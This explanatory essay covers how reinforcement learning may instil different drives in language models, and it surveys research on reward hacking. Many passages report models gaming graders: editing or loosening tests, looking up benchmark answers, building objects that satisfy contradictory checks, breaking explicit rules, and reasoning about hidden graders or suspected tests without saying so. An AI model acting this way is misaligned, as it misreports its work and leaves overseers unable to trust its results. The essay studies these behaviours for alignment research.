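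Both errors occur in real training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) acknowledges that the final test result on software tasks sometimes wrongly rewards or penalises an agent's work. Its developers also had to stop agents from looking up the solution. They deleted later changes, including the official fix, from the history of the code that the agent receives, and blocked the commands that could download the fix again.

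For several programming datasets, the *Olmo 3* developers used models to write both solutions and tests. They ran the tests on the solutions, kept only the problems whose solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and discarded the tests that failed. This filtering can't remove a misunderstanding that the solution and the tests share, because the solution still passes those tests.

Benchmarks give a rough idea of how common wrongful rejection can be. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real software problems for comparing coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. The audit, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about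 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if every problem outside the audit is sound.

The rate could be higher or lower in training data than in a benchmark, because developers filter training data. Many remove problems that their model already solves easily, which leaves a higher proportion of problems with broken tests, since those look difficult. For mathematics and science, however, *GLM-5* reports keeping only difficult problems that a stronger model could solve, which should remove many with wrong reference answers. And problems that the model fails on every attempt have no effect on training.

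Evidence about wrongful acceptance comes mostly from models caught exploiting it. NIST, the US standards agency, collected several cases in 2025. The evaluation organisation METR saw models modify the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI found some models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. These cases show that models can find flaws in graders, but not how many graders in a training mixture have them.

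### A mixture of 100 episodes

The following invented mixture shows how a few flawed graders can affect the average. Each reward is 1 or 0, and the four models again have identical skills.

| Situation | Episodes | Task completion | User intent | Outcome: correct work | Grader approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound grader, and all four aims agree | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Tests reject correct work, and the model can tell | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
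| Tests reject correct work, with no clue | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too hard to solve honestly, but a shortcut passes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Careless instruction, and the grader checks its exact words | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Judge rewards a tone that suits the user, which the prompt did not request | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Average reward** | | **0.88** | **0.89** | **0.84** | **0.98** |

The first three drives score similarly, and their order depends on the invented shares. More checkable constraints, as in the mixture for Olmo's Think model, favour a task-completion drive, and more open-ended chat favours a user-intent drive.

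Grader approval comes first for a more general reason. In any episode, a model with this drive chooses the action it expects to score highest. If its expectation is right, none of the other three models can choose an action that scores higher. It therefore does at least as well as they do, and better wherever they give up reward for something else. It can fall behind only if it misjudges the grader or spends too much effort predicting it.

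Its advantage over another drive can be written as

Δ = d·g − c

where d is the share of episodes in which the other drive's choice scores less than the best one available, g is the average reward lost in those episodes, and c is the average cost of guessing, including mistakes. In the example, user intent gives up a full point in nine episodes out of 100, so Δ is 0.09 if guessing costs nothing. If those graders gave half marks to the user-intent model's work, Δ would be 0.045.

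Mistakes can quickly erase this advantage. Suppose the approval-seeking model guesses correctly in only four-fifths of the 14 episodes where a guess matters, so it earns 11.2 points there instead of 14. It then earns less than the user-intent model if it also spoils more than about 7% of the 84 sound episodes by suspecting a flaw that does not exist. If it guesses correctly only half the time, that threshold drops to about 2%.

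Thinking about the grader also makes the reasoning longer, though the penalty for this may be small. When NVIDIA trained the video specialist for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a correct answer kept its full reward if the reasoning took up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward then fell steadily to 95% at 4,096 tokens and went no lower. Under this rule, 1,000 extra tokens about the grader would lower the reward by at most 0.016, much less than the 0.09 advantage in the example.

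Such a length penalty could matter more with other training methods. *GLM-5* divides each advantage by the spread of scores within its group. If a length penalty were added, scores in a group where every attempt was correct would differ only because of length. Dividing by that tiny spread would magnify the differences to roughly the size of an ordinary difference between passing and failing. Training on sound episodes would then noticeably discourage unnecessary thought about the grader.

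Better graders would reduce grader approval's advantage but not reverse it. If developers repaired all four faulty tests and closed the three loopholes, the averages would become 0.92 for task completion, 0.93 for user intent, 0.88 for correct work and 0.97 for grader approval. The remaining gap of 0.04 between user intent and grader approval would come entirely from careless instructions. Closing it would require graders that reward what users meant even when the users asked for something else.

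### Why high scores leave the drive open

In the 84 sound episodes, all four drives earn the same reward, so we can't tell from success in them which drive a model has. The earlier example of an agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). When the researchers moved the coin to random places in the game, CoinRun, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin.

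The training levels were already highly varied, because a program generated a new layout each time. The agent learned from this variety to cope with new obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

Two of their other experiments show how arbitrary the learned aim can be. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape, though training had rewarded both equally. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, which were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, so it had learned to pursue keys even though they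 were useful only for opening chests.

Language models present the same difficulty on a larger scale. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, a 2026 paper, reports separate training runs on five datasets, so the effect of each can be seen. After training on long tasks with tools, the model was much less likely to act without looking for information. On an office automation benchmark, the share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. This is a clear improvement, but looking for information before acting serves all four drives.

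The CoinRun remedy works for some pairs of drives. Developers who want a model to pursue user intent rather than literal task completion can add carelessly worded instructions to the mixture and make sure the graders reward the sensible reading, so that a literal-minded model loses reward. But the remedy fails against grader approval, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out. However developers vary the tasks, a model that aims at whatever earns reward will do what the graders reward. If it predicts the graders correctly, it scores at least as well in wider training as a model that cares about the user.

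Developers could try to make the model mispredict what the grader rewards by leaving a false clue in the task, such as a note claiming that the grader rewards something the user would not want, when it actually rewards what the user does want. A model that trusted the note would lose reward. It might then learn to care less about graders, or it might only learn to be more suspicious of such notes, and developers could not tell which from the scores alone.

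### Telling the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable

Inoculation prompting changes the instruction instead of the grader. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable, with a line such as "Make the tests pass by any means, even if the code is wrong." They leave this line out when people use the model. In the earlier example of the retailer's faulty tests, the extra line would let a model that follows its instructions put the orders in the wrong month and earn the reward.

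Of the 100 episodes, the line would cover the two with detectably faulty tests and the three with loopholes. The average for task completion would rise from 0.88 to 0.93, and for user intent from 0.89 to 0.94. Grader approval would stay at 0.98. The model that wants correct work would stay at 0.84, because wrong code is still wrong when the instructions permit it. If the instructions also spelled out what the grader rewarded in the nine episodes with careless or incomplete requests, task completion and user intent would both reach 0.98.

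Inoculation therefore narrows or removes the extra reward for aiming at grader approval, but doesn't penalise that aim. A model that already aims at approval does equally well with or without the line. If developers add the line only where they know of a flaw, it misses the flaws they haven't found, but adding it everywhere gives the model constant practice at working out how graders can be exploited.

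Højmark and colleagues call inoculation prompting a partial remedy and cite work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in new situations. One reason may be that the model still practises reasoning about the grader. Even a model with good intentions has to study the grader to use the prompt's permission to exploit it, and training reinforces that reasoning along with the rest of a successful attempt. Whether the model stops studying the grader when the permission is absent depends on how it has learned to respond to the instruction.

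### Fit to the reward and the head start

The average rewards measure how well each drive fits the mixture, not how often each drive guides the model's attempts when reinforcement learning begins. The drive that fits best could still have little influence at the end of training if it rarely guides attempts at the start.

We can compare the two effects using the toy equation for the spread of a drive. Suppose user intent guides nearly all attempts at first, grader approval guides a small share p₀, and their average rewards stay fixed, with a gap of Δ between them. The training needed for grader approval to guide half the attempts is then roughly proportional to 1/(p₀·Δ). It takes 2.25 times as long if the gap falls from 0.09 to 0.04, as it did with the better graders in the example, and about nine times as long if the starting share falls from 1% to 0.1%. If there is no gap, grader approval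 has no reward advantage, and Geodesic's equation suggests that the more common drive would tend to extend its lead.

Pretraining gives every candidate drive some head start, since the text includes people following instructions, helping each other, pursuing their own ends and trying to please examiners. Developers then shift the balance before reinforcement learning begins. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, they filtered the software repair examples that the model would imitate, removing attempts that used forbidden commands to reach outside code or past changes, and flagging attempts that changed code without running tests, even when they completed the task. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, they wrote examples of reasoning about why a request might be unsafe and what limits should apply to the answer. Both steps should make conscientious work more common when reinforcement learning starts, though neither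 report measures the effect on drives.

Training before reinforcement learning may also help a model to anticipate graders. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes training its model at this stage to pick the best of several solutions to mathematics and programming problems, so that it could serve as a judge. The ability to predict a judge's choice would help a model that aimed to be chosen, but it does not give a model that aim.

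## Following the instruction: the task as written and what the user meant

A model with either a task-completion or a user-intent drive gets its goal from the person who gives the task, so it has no preferred outcome that carries over from one task to the next. Unlike a model with a task-completion drive, one with a user-intent drive treats the instruction as only one piece of evidence about what the person wants.

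### Reading the goal from the prompt

A task-completion drive would be a general procedure that takes its goal from the prompt. The model reads the prompt, works out what would count as finished, chooses steps that it expects to lead there, checks the result against the instruction and stops. Only the goal changes between a geometry problem and a sales report, so the procedure could carry over to almost any task. In the toy model of competing drives, this kind of transfer gives a drive an advantage.

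DeepMind trained agents along these lines in 2021, without using language. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates both the landscape and the games. Each player's goal is built from simple conditions, such as being near, seeing or holding something. One goal might be

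g = (φ₁ and φ₂) or (φ₂ and φ₃ and φ₄)

where φ₁ is holding a purple sphere, φ₂ is being near a yellow sphere, φ₃ is seeing an opponent, and φ₄ is that opponent not holding the yellow sphere. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every time step in which its goal holds and 0 otherwise, over a game of 900 steps.

The agent's input contains its view of the world and its own goal, but not its reward. An agent that ignored the goal and always chased purple spheres would do well only in games that happened to reward it. After training on about 700,000 games, the agent could play kinds of game it had never seen, including a version of capture the flag, and it earned some reward on every held-out task that a human could solve. When it didn't know how to reach a goal, it sometimes experimented until it recognised that it had succeeded, presumably by comparing the scene with the goal, since it couldn't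 see the reward. A huge supply of tasks was not enough by itself, because drawing games evenly from the whole space worked much less well than continually adjusting them to the agent's performance.

XLand shows that training can produce a general skill of pursuing whatever goal appears in the input. It can't show whether such an agent aims at the goal or at satisfying the grader, because the program computes the reward directly from the stated goal. The agent also had to learn from reward what "near" meant, so the task as stated and the task as graded could hardly differ for it. A language model already knows what "near" and "fix" mean when reinforcement learning begins, and it can interpret an instruction differently from the grader.

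### What serving the user adds

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so a module that simply retries will charge customers twice. To serve the owner, the agent has to read the logs, notice the risk of double charging and infer that each order should be charged once, even though the owner has never thought about this.

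Liu and colleagues describe this with three sets of requirements. R contains the true requirements, R̃ the ones the user understands and states, and R̂ the agent's current estimate. Finished work x succeeds only if it meets every true requirement:

U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

Each r is 1 if the work meets that requirement and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the instruction literally keeps R̂ equal to R̃, so it learns of a missing requirement only after the user sees the damage and sends a new instruction. An agent that serves the user instead moves R̂ towards R before delivering anything.

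Strictly, R describes what the project needs. It matches the user's intent only if the user would agree with it after seeing the same evidence. That is a safe assumption about double charges and a poor one about the colour of a button, where the answer exists only in the user's head, if anywhere. A user-intent drive therefore also needs a sense of when to ask. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability q, a wrong guess loses value L, and a question costs k in delay and annoyance. If the user can settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

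q·L > k

To apply this rule, the agent has to estimate how uncertain it is, how much the detail matters and how much this user minds interruptions. An agent driven to complete tasks doesn't need these estimates.

### What favours each drive in training

Pretraining gives both drives a head start, but task completion has some practical advantages in reinforcement learning. The instruction is always in the prompt, the model doesn't need to understand the person who wrote it, and most graders check something close to the instruction.

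Real instructions are usually incomplete, which favours user intent as the drive that training instils. Liu and colleagues analysed 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project. A grader that checked for these additions would reward a model for looking beyond the instruction.

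Graders rarely check directly whether a model did what the user meant, and many training tasks have no user. If a model answers a one-turn programming task with a sensible question, it has submitted no code, so it gets no reward from the hidden tests. This kind of training discourages questions even where a careful contractor would ask one.

A different weakness of task completion is that tests often check things the instruction leaves open. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how common this is in benchmarks for coding agents. They asked two language models to picture competent developers who know the project and have read the task but haven't seen the tests. A task is overspecified if some of those developers' correct fixes would fail the tests. For example, one task asks for a date form that doesn't crash when someone enters an enormous year, but the tests accept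 only the exact text "0-0-0", which the task never mentions.

Both judges flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. On tasks whose status was already known, they caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks in Verified. Of the 2,186 failed solutions they regraded, 61% passed. Some of these may still have been wrong, because loosened tests can also let mistakes through. When the researchers forced the same loosening on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed solutions passed.

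These figures come from benchmarks, but training tasks built from past software fixes in the same way probably have the same fault. Following the instruction and understanding the user are not enough to earn the reward on such tasks, because the model must also guess a detail that the test's author happened to choose. Other tests reward a modest amount of inference. Aggarwal and Hu count a task as sound if its tests add only what a careful reader would infer, such as the standard type of error to raise. An extremely literal model could fail even these tests.

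### When the tests contradict the instruction

The impossible benchmarks mentioned earlier come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which made the instruction and the tests conflict to see which one models put first. A language model altered the tests for 103 programming-contest problems and 349 real software repairs so that no correct solution could pass. In one version, it changed a single expected value, so a function whose correct answer is 4, for example, has to return 5. In the other, it added a contradictory test beside the original, so the function has to return both 4 and 5. For the software repairs, the researchers confirmed that the original human fix failed the altered tests.

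The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions forbade editing. In the main experiments, the prompt also told them to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the specification. Any pass therefore meant that the model had broken an instruction. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repairs in which one test value had been changed, and 2.9% of the contest problems with the same kind of change. On repairs with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%, and the average across all eight models was 38%.

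Anthropic has since tested newer models on its own impossible coding problems, and *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of its findings, gives the rates. The table shows how much the wording of the prompt matters. Anthropic's problems differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

| Model | Impossible tasks | Passed with loose or no guidance | Passed with strict guidance |
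|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Contest problems, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Contest problems, contradictory tests | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Software repairs, contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Software repairs, contradictory tests | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |

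A model that aimed only to complete the task as written should almost never pass the tests under strict guidance. GPT-5 comes close to this on contest problems but is far from it on software repairs. The pass rates under loose guidance are harder to interpret, because the loosest ImpossibleBench prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. Doing both is impossible, so a model that passed had obeyed one of the two instructions. But when Zhong and colleagues dropped the demand to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the contest problems. These models apparently treated passing as part of the task without being told to.

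The effect of the strict wording fits a task-completion drive if the wording clarified which part of the task had priority, but it also fits a grader-approval drive if the wording changed what the model expected to be rewarded for.

In another variation, the agents could submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. Without this option, an agent that refused to cheat kept receiving notices that it had failed. On repairs with contradictory tests, the option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models therefore seem to have cheated largely because they had no accepted way to finish, which would be odd if passing the tests were their overriding goal.

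Some of the passes also look more like corrections of a faulty test than attempts to satisfy it. In one example, an altered test wrongly expected a copied object to hold a different type from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 edited the test so that the types had to match, and correctly explained why. The edit broke the rule against changing tests but left the code correct. On repairs with contradictory tests, the Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests, so their cheating rates may overstate how often they preferred the tests to the specification. GPT-5 showed that preference more clearly when it built an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, which satisfied two contradictory checks at once but made the program worse.

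Newer results suggest that this behaviour has become less common but has not disappeared. In Anthropic's impossible tasks for agents that operate a computer screen, Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 13.3% of cases with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with a warning. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). The UK's AI Security Institute asked five models to find a hidden string of text in a simulated computer system while following rules about how to do it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

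The security institute's figures combine prohibited actions with shortcuts that merely departed from the intended route. NIST defines cheating similarly broadly, as violating the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. That definition is suitable for checking whether a test is valid, but it is less useful for telling drives apart, since a model that finds the string by an unforeseen but permitted route has completed the task as written. Runs in which a model breaks an explicit instruction are much better evidence against a task-completion drive.

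### When the request leaves something out

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, from their analysis of incomplete instructions. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five true requirements, all of which the agent can discover from the project's code, records or behaviour. In 39% of tasks, the opening instruction covers none of the five, and it never covers more than two. After each failed attempt, a simulated user reports a visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice.

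The researchers ran each model under three conditions. In the literal condition, they prompted it to treat the instruction as complete. In the evidence condition, they prompted it to investigate and decide for itself what the work must contain. In the third condition, they gave it the full specification. The table gives the share of tasks in which the first attempt met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal | Evidence | Full specification |
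|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 81.3% |

All eight stronger models did 53 to 67 percentage points worse in the evidence condition than with the full specification. Further attempts helped mainly with problems the user had reported. The models fixed 37% to 59% of those by the next attempt, but resolved at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone complained about them.

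These results concern ability more than inclination. The prompt told the models whether to look beyond the instruction, so a model with a task-completion drive would also have investigated in the evidence condition, where investigating was part of the task. Many runs failed because the agent did not use the evidence. In an audit of 100 failed runs, 25 agents replaced a rule documented in the project with one they had made up, and 21 ran a check that displayed the problem but never fixed it.

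A model's ability still affects which drive training instils, because reinforcement learning can strengthen attempts to serve the user only when they succeed. If a training mixture rewarded meeting all five requirements, MiMo-v2.6-Pro would receive an average reward of 0.28 by investigating and 0.11 by following the instruction literally. If the mixture checked only the stated requirements, investigating would make each attempt longer without increasing the reward.

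*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coding agents benefit from asking clarifying questions. Its 100 tasks are based on commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements, then builds the software without further contact. When GPT-5.6 Luna could not ask questions, its software passed every acceptance test in 6% of tasks. This rose to 49% when it could ask questions and 75% when it was given all the requirements at the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. Of the nine models tested with questions allowed, GPT-6 Astra did best, at 67%.

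The rule favours asking at the start of these projects, because q is very high and a few questions are a small burden compared with a failed delivery. But the agents' instructions told them to clarify important details, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have asked unprompted. *ClarEval* (2026) makes coding problems ambiguous by removing the goal, omitting constraints or using vague terms, but it also tells the agent to ask when something is unclear. Asking doesn't guarantee understanding either. In a quiz afterwards, the agents in *SWE-Clar* still gave wrong answers on between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

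Developers could put this skill into the training mixture. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes using reward to train models to ask better questions about underspecified software tasks. How much this would strengthen a user-intent drive depends on what earns the reward. Counting questions would teach a model to ask them whether or not they helped, while a grader that compared the finished work with what the user turned out to want would reward only the helpful ones.

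### Rewarding good conduct in a small part of the mixture

OpenAI has tested whether rewarding good conduct in one part of a training mixture changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard training mixture with invented conversations designed to exercise 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

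The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three showed a significant decline. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding exploitation rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1. This is a large improvement given that the extra training involved no code, but the model is still far from reliable.

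The traits only partly overlap with serving a user's intent. In one example, a user who is abruptly stopping a sedative asks for calm films and says they don't need a doctor. The trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and recommends medical advice before it suggests any films. This may be what the user would want on reflection, but it goes against a wish they just expressed. Other traits concern fairness to people outside the conversation, whose interests may conflict with the user's.

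A control experiment further weakens the link to user intent. The researchers trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. It showed no significant gain on any of the ten evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The rest of the training mixture may already have rewarded helpfulness so much that a little more made no difference, or helpfulness may generalise less well than the other traits. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

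However, the trained disposition is more than obedience. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless medical adviser, average scores on health evaluations fell by 0.251 for the comparison model and 0.119 for the trait-trained one. Both responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful advice. A model that simply carried out any task would have followed both prompts.

Refusals account for part of the change, since they rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use, although by a smaller average of 3.6 points, which counts against the possibility that it had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them.

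Good conduct can therefore spread well beyond the tasks that reward it, but it's less clear that a single drive causes this. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between different alignment evaluations was only about 0.1, and the strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation. That suggests some shared tendencies alongside many separate ones.

### Is "as specified" a stable target?

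In XLand, a program can check whether a goal holds at any moment, but a written instruction has to be interpreted, and people disagree about how much it implies. Aggarwal and Hu's definition of an overspecified test depends on what imagined competent developers would consider a correct fix. Their two judges often disagreed when applying it. On SWE-bench Verified, their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale for 11% of the tasks.

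Models can read too much into a specification as well as too little. On *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents had to turn written specifications into automatic checks. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks, and the false alarms came from checks that asserted more than the specification required. A model that reviewed its own work this way might put effort into meeting requirements that nobody had set.

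Sometimes the tests are the specification. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), on agents that rebuild existing applications, describes a generated test that typed text into a web page before the page was ready to receive it, faster than any real user would. The agent had instructions to satisfy the test, so it bypassed the page's normal way of handling input. In one sense it completed the task as specified, but the result was bad engineering that the project's owner presumably didn't want.

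A model can also interpret an instruction flexibly to make the task easier. The summary of Anthropic's findings lists models silently reinterpreting problems and using narrow semantic arguments to get around explicit constraints. A model with a task-completion drive might do this while still aiming at the task, if it favoured whichever reading was easiest to satisfy.

"As specified" is therefore a reasonably stable target where shared conventions settle what an instruction means. That probably covers most of the tasks in a mixture, including most mathematics problems and the roughly three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified that the judges did not flag. On other tasks, the model needs another basis for choosing between readings, and it gets one from the graders during training. Rubrics that reward meeting unstated needs train it towards what the user meant, while hidden tests that require an arbitrary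 detail train it towards what the grader will accept. If neither applies, the model may settle on the easiest reading. A task-completion drive is thus likely to merge with one of the other drives on the tasks where telling them apart would matter most.

A user's intent can be unsettled too, as with the shop owner who had no view about duplicate charges until they happened. But the agent can show the owner the logs and ask, and the answer can settle what the original instruction leaves open.

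## Winning the grader's approval

A model with a grader-approval drive acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so its behaviour should change whenever that belief changes. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They count anything that judges the work as a grader, including a monitor that watches the model in ordinary use. They also say the drive can vary between kinds of task, because a model might rely on simple habits in conversation but think hard about graders when a programming task resembles its training.

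### Seeking, hacking and reasoning about graders

A model can hack its reward without a drive to win the grader's approval. It may only have learned a habit, such as skipping difficult tests. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points, although it had no concept of a grader.

Reasoning about graders is different from seeking their approval. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI calls this reasoning metagaming, a term from tabletop games for choosing a move using knowledge from outside the story. A model is metagaming if it considers whether there might be hidden tests or monitoring not mentioned in its task, even if it then ignores them and does what the user asked. A model could also seek approval without metagaming, for example when the prompt describes the grader.

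Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, misses some cases of this drive. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to bring out reward-seeking on two checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, but wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%.

Anthropic has found similar gaps by looking inside its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, though this alone doesn't show that approval was its aim.

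### Why a note in the prompt is not enough

An easy test is to tell the model in the prompt what the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short Python exercises. They added a note saying that the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as the user, preferred the opposite. Then they swapped the two preferences and measured how much the code changed. When they ordered a model to please one party at all costs, the test correctly identified that party. It also showed that both o3 checkpoints tended to favour the grader's preference.

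The test gave inconsistent results when the researchers used it to compare the checkpoints. With the note in the user's message, the late checkpoint followed the grader over the user by 69 percentage points and the early one by 56. With the note in either of the two other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gap. The results for GPT-5.5, a newer model, were even less stable. Its gaps in the grader's favour were 19 and 40 points in one arrangement, but fell to −9 and −5 when the researchers added one line hinting at a subtle bug.

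The most likely cause is that an explicit conflict between named parties looks like a test. GPT-5.5 wrote in one run, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" If a model treats the prompt as a possible test, its choice may reflect its guess about what the researchers want, and so reveal little about how it responds to graders it takes to be real. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which would weaken its response to any note in the prompt.

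### Changing the belief through training

Synthetic document finetuning gives a model a belief through training rather than through the prompt. Researchers train the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that all assume some false claim, and afterwards the model tends to act as if the claim were true. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used such documents to give models beliefs about what reward models prefer. The models then began to behave in the ways they believed reward models prefer.

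Højmark and colleagues start by describing an imaginary world, such as one in which OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to ordinary for-loops. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, totalling some ten million tokens. One document is the script of a training video in which an engineer tells colleagues that comprehensions score better. The model under study then learns to predict the text of these documents, as it did in pretraining.

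The documents describe what the grader and other parties prefer, but not how AI models behave. If they showed models writing comprehensions, the model under study might copy that behavior, and the researchers would mistake imitation for reward-seeking.

Teaching the model about only one party's preference gave ambiguous evidence about which party it cared about. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users could learn that graders like comprehensions and infer that users might like them too.

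The contrastive method prevents this inference by giving the two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and a second copy trains on the reverse. The researchers matched the number of documents and the amount of text for each party so that neither got more coverage in training.

The experiment compared four parties, in six pairings: the grader, the worldwide community of people who write code with language models, OpenAI's leadership as the developer, and EU law as a control that should matter little to Python style. Besides comprehensions, it tested single against double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices has a right answer in general, so the model has little reason to switch except to please someone.

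### The grader gap

For a feature f, such as comprehensions, the grader gap is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the share of outputs that have feature f. G_f means the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means the other party prefers the opposite. The second term reverses both preferences.

A simplified calculation shows what the gap measures. Suppose a model follows the grader in a share g of runs and the other party in a share d, and otherwise uses comprehensions at its usual rate b. The two rates are then

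R(G_f, D_¬f) = g + (1 − g − d)·b

R(G_¬f, D_f) = d + (1 − g − d)·b

and the gap is g − d. The model's usual taste in code cancels out. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both parties or that it follows each of them equally often.

Changes in percentages are hard to compare when a model almost always or almost never uses a feature, because the rate has little room to change. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore use the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate R are ln(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 5% is 1.65, while a rise from 48% to 52% is only 0.16.

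### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model aims at, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. They used tasks in which the three parties wanted different things, and trained each copy only on attempts that served its assigned party. They also rewrote the reasoning in these attempts to present pleasing that party as the model's own aim.

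On short Python exercises, each copy's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. For example, the copy that served the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions. On three other sets of coding tasks, the copy that served users slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, though, and training moved the copy towards users on all four sets. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at measuring exactly how much it favours one party over another.

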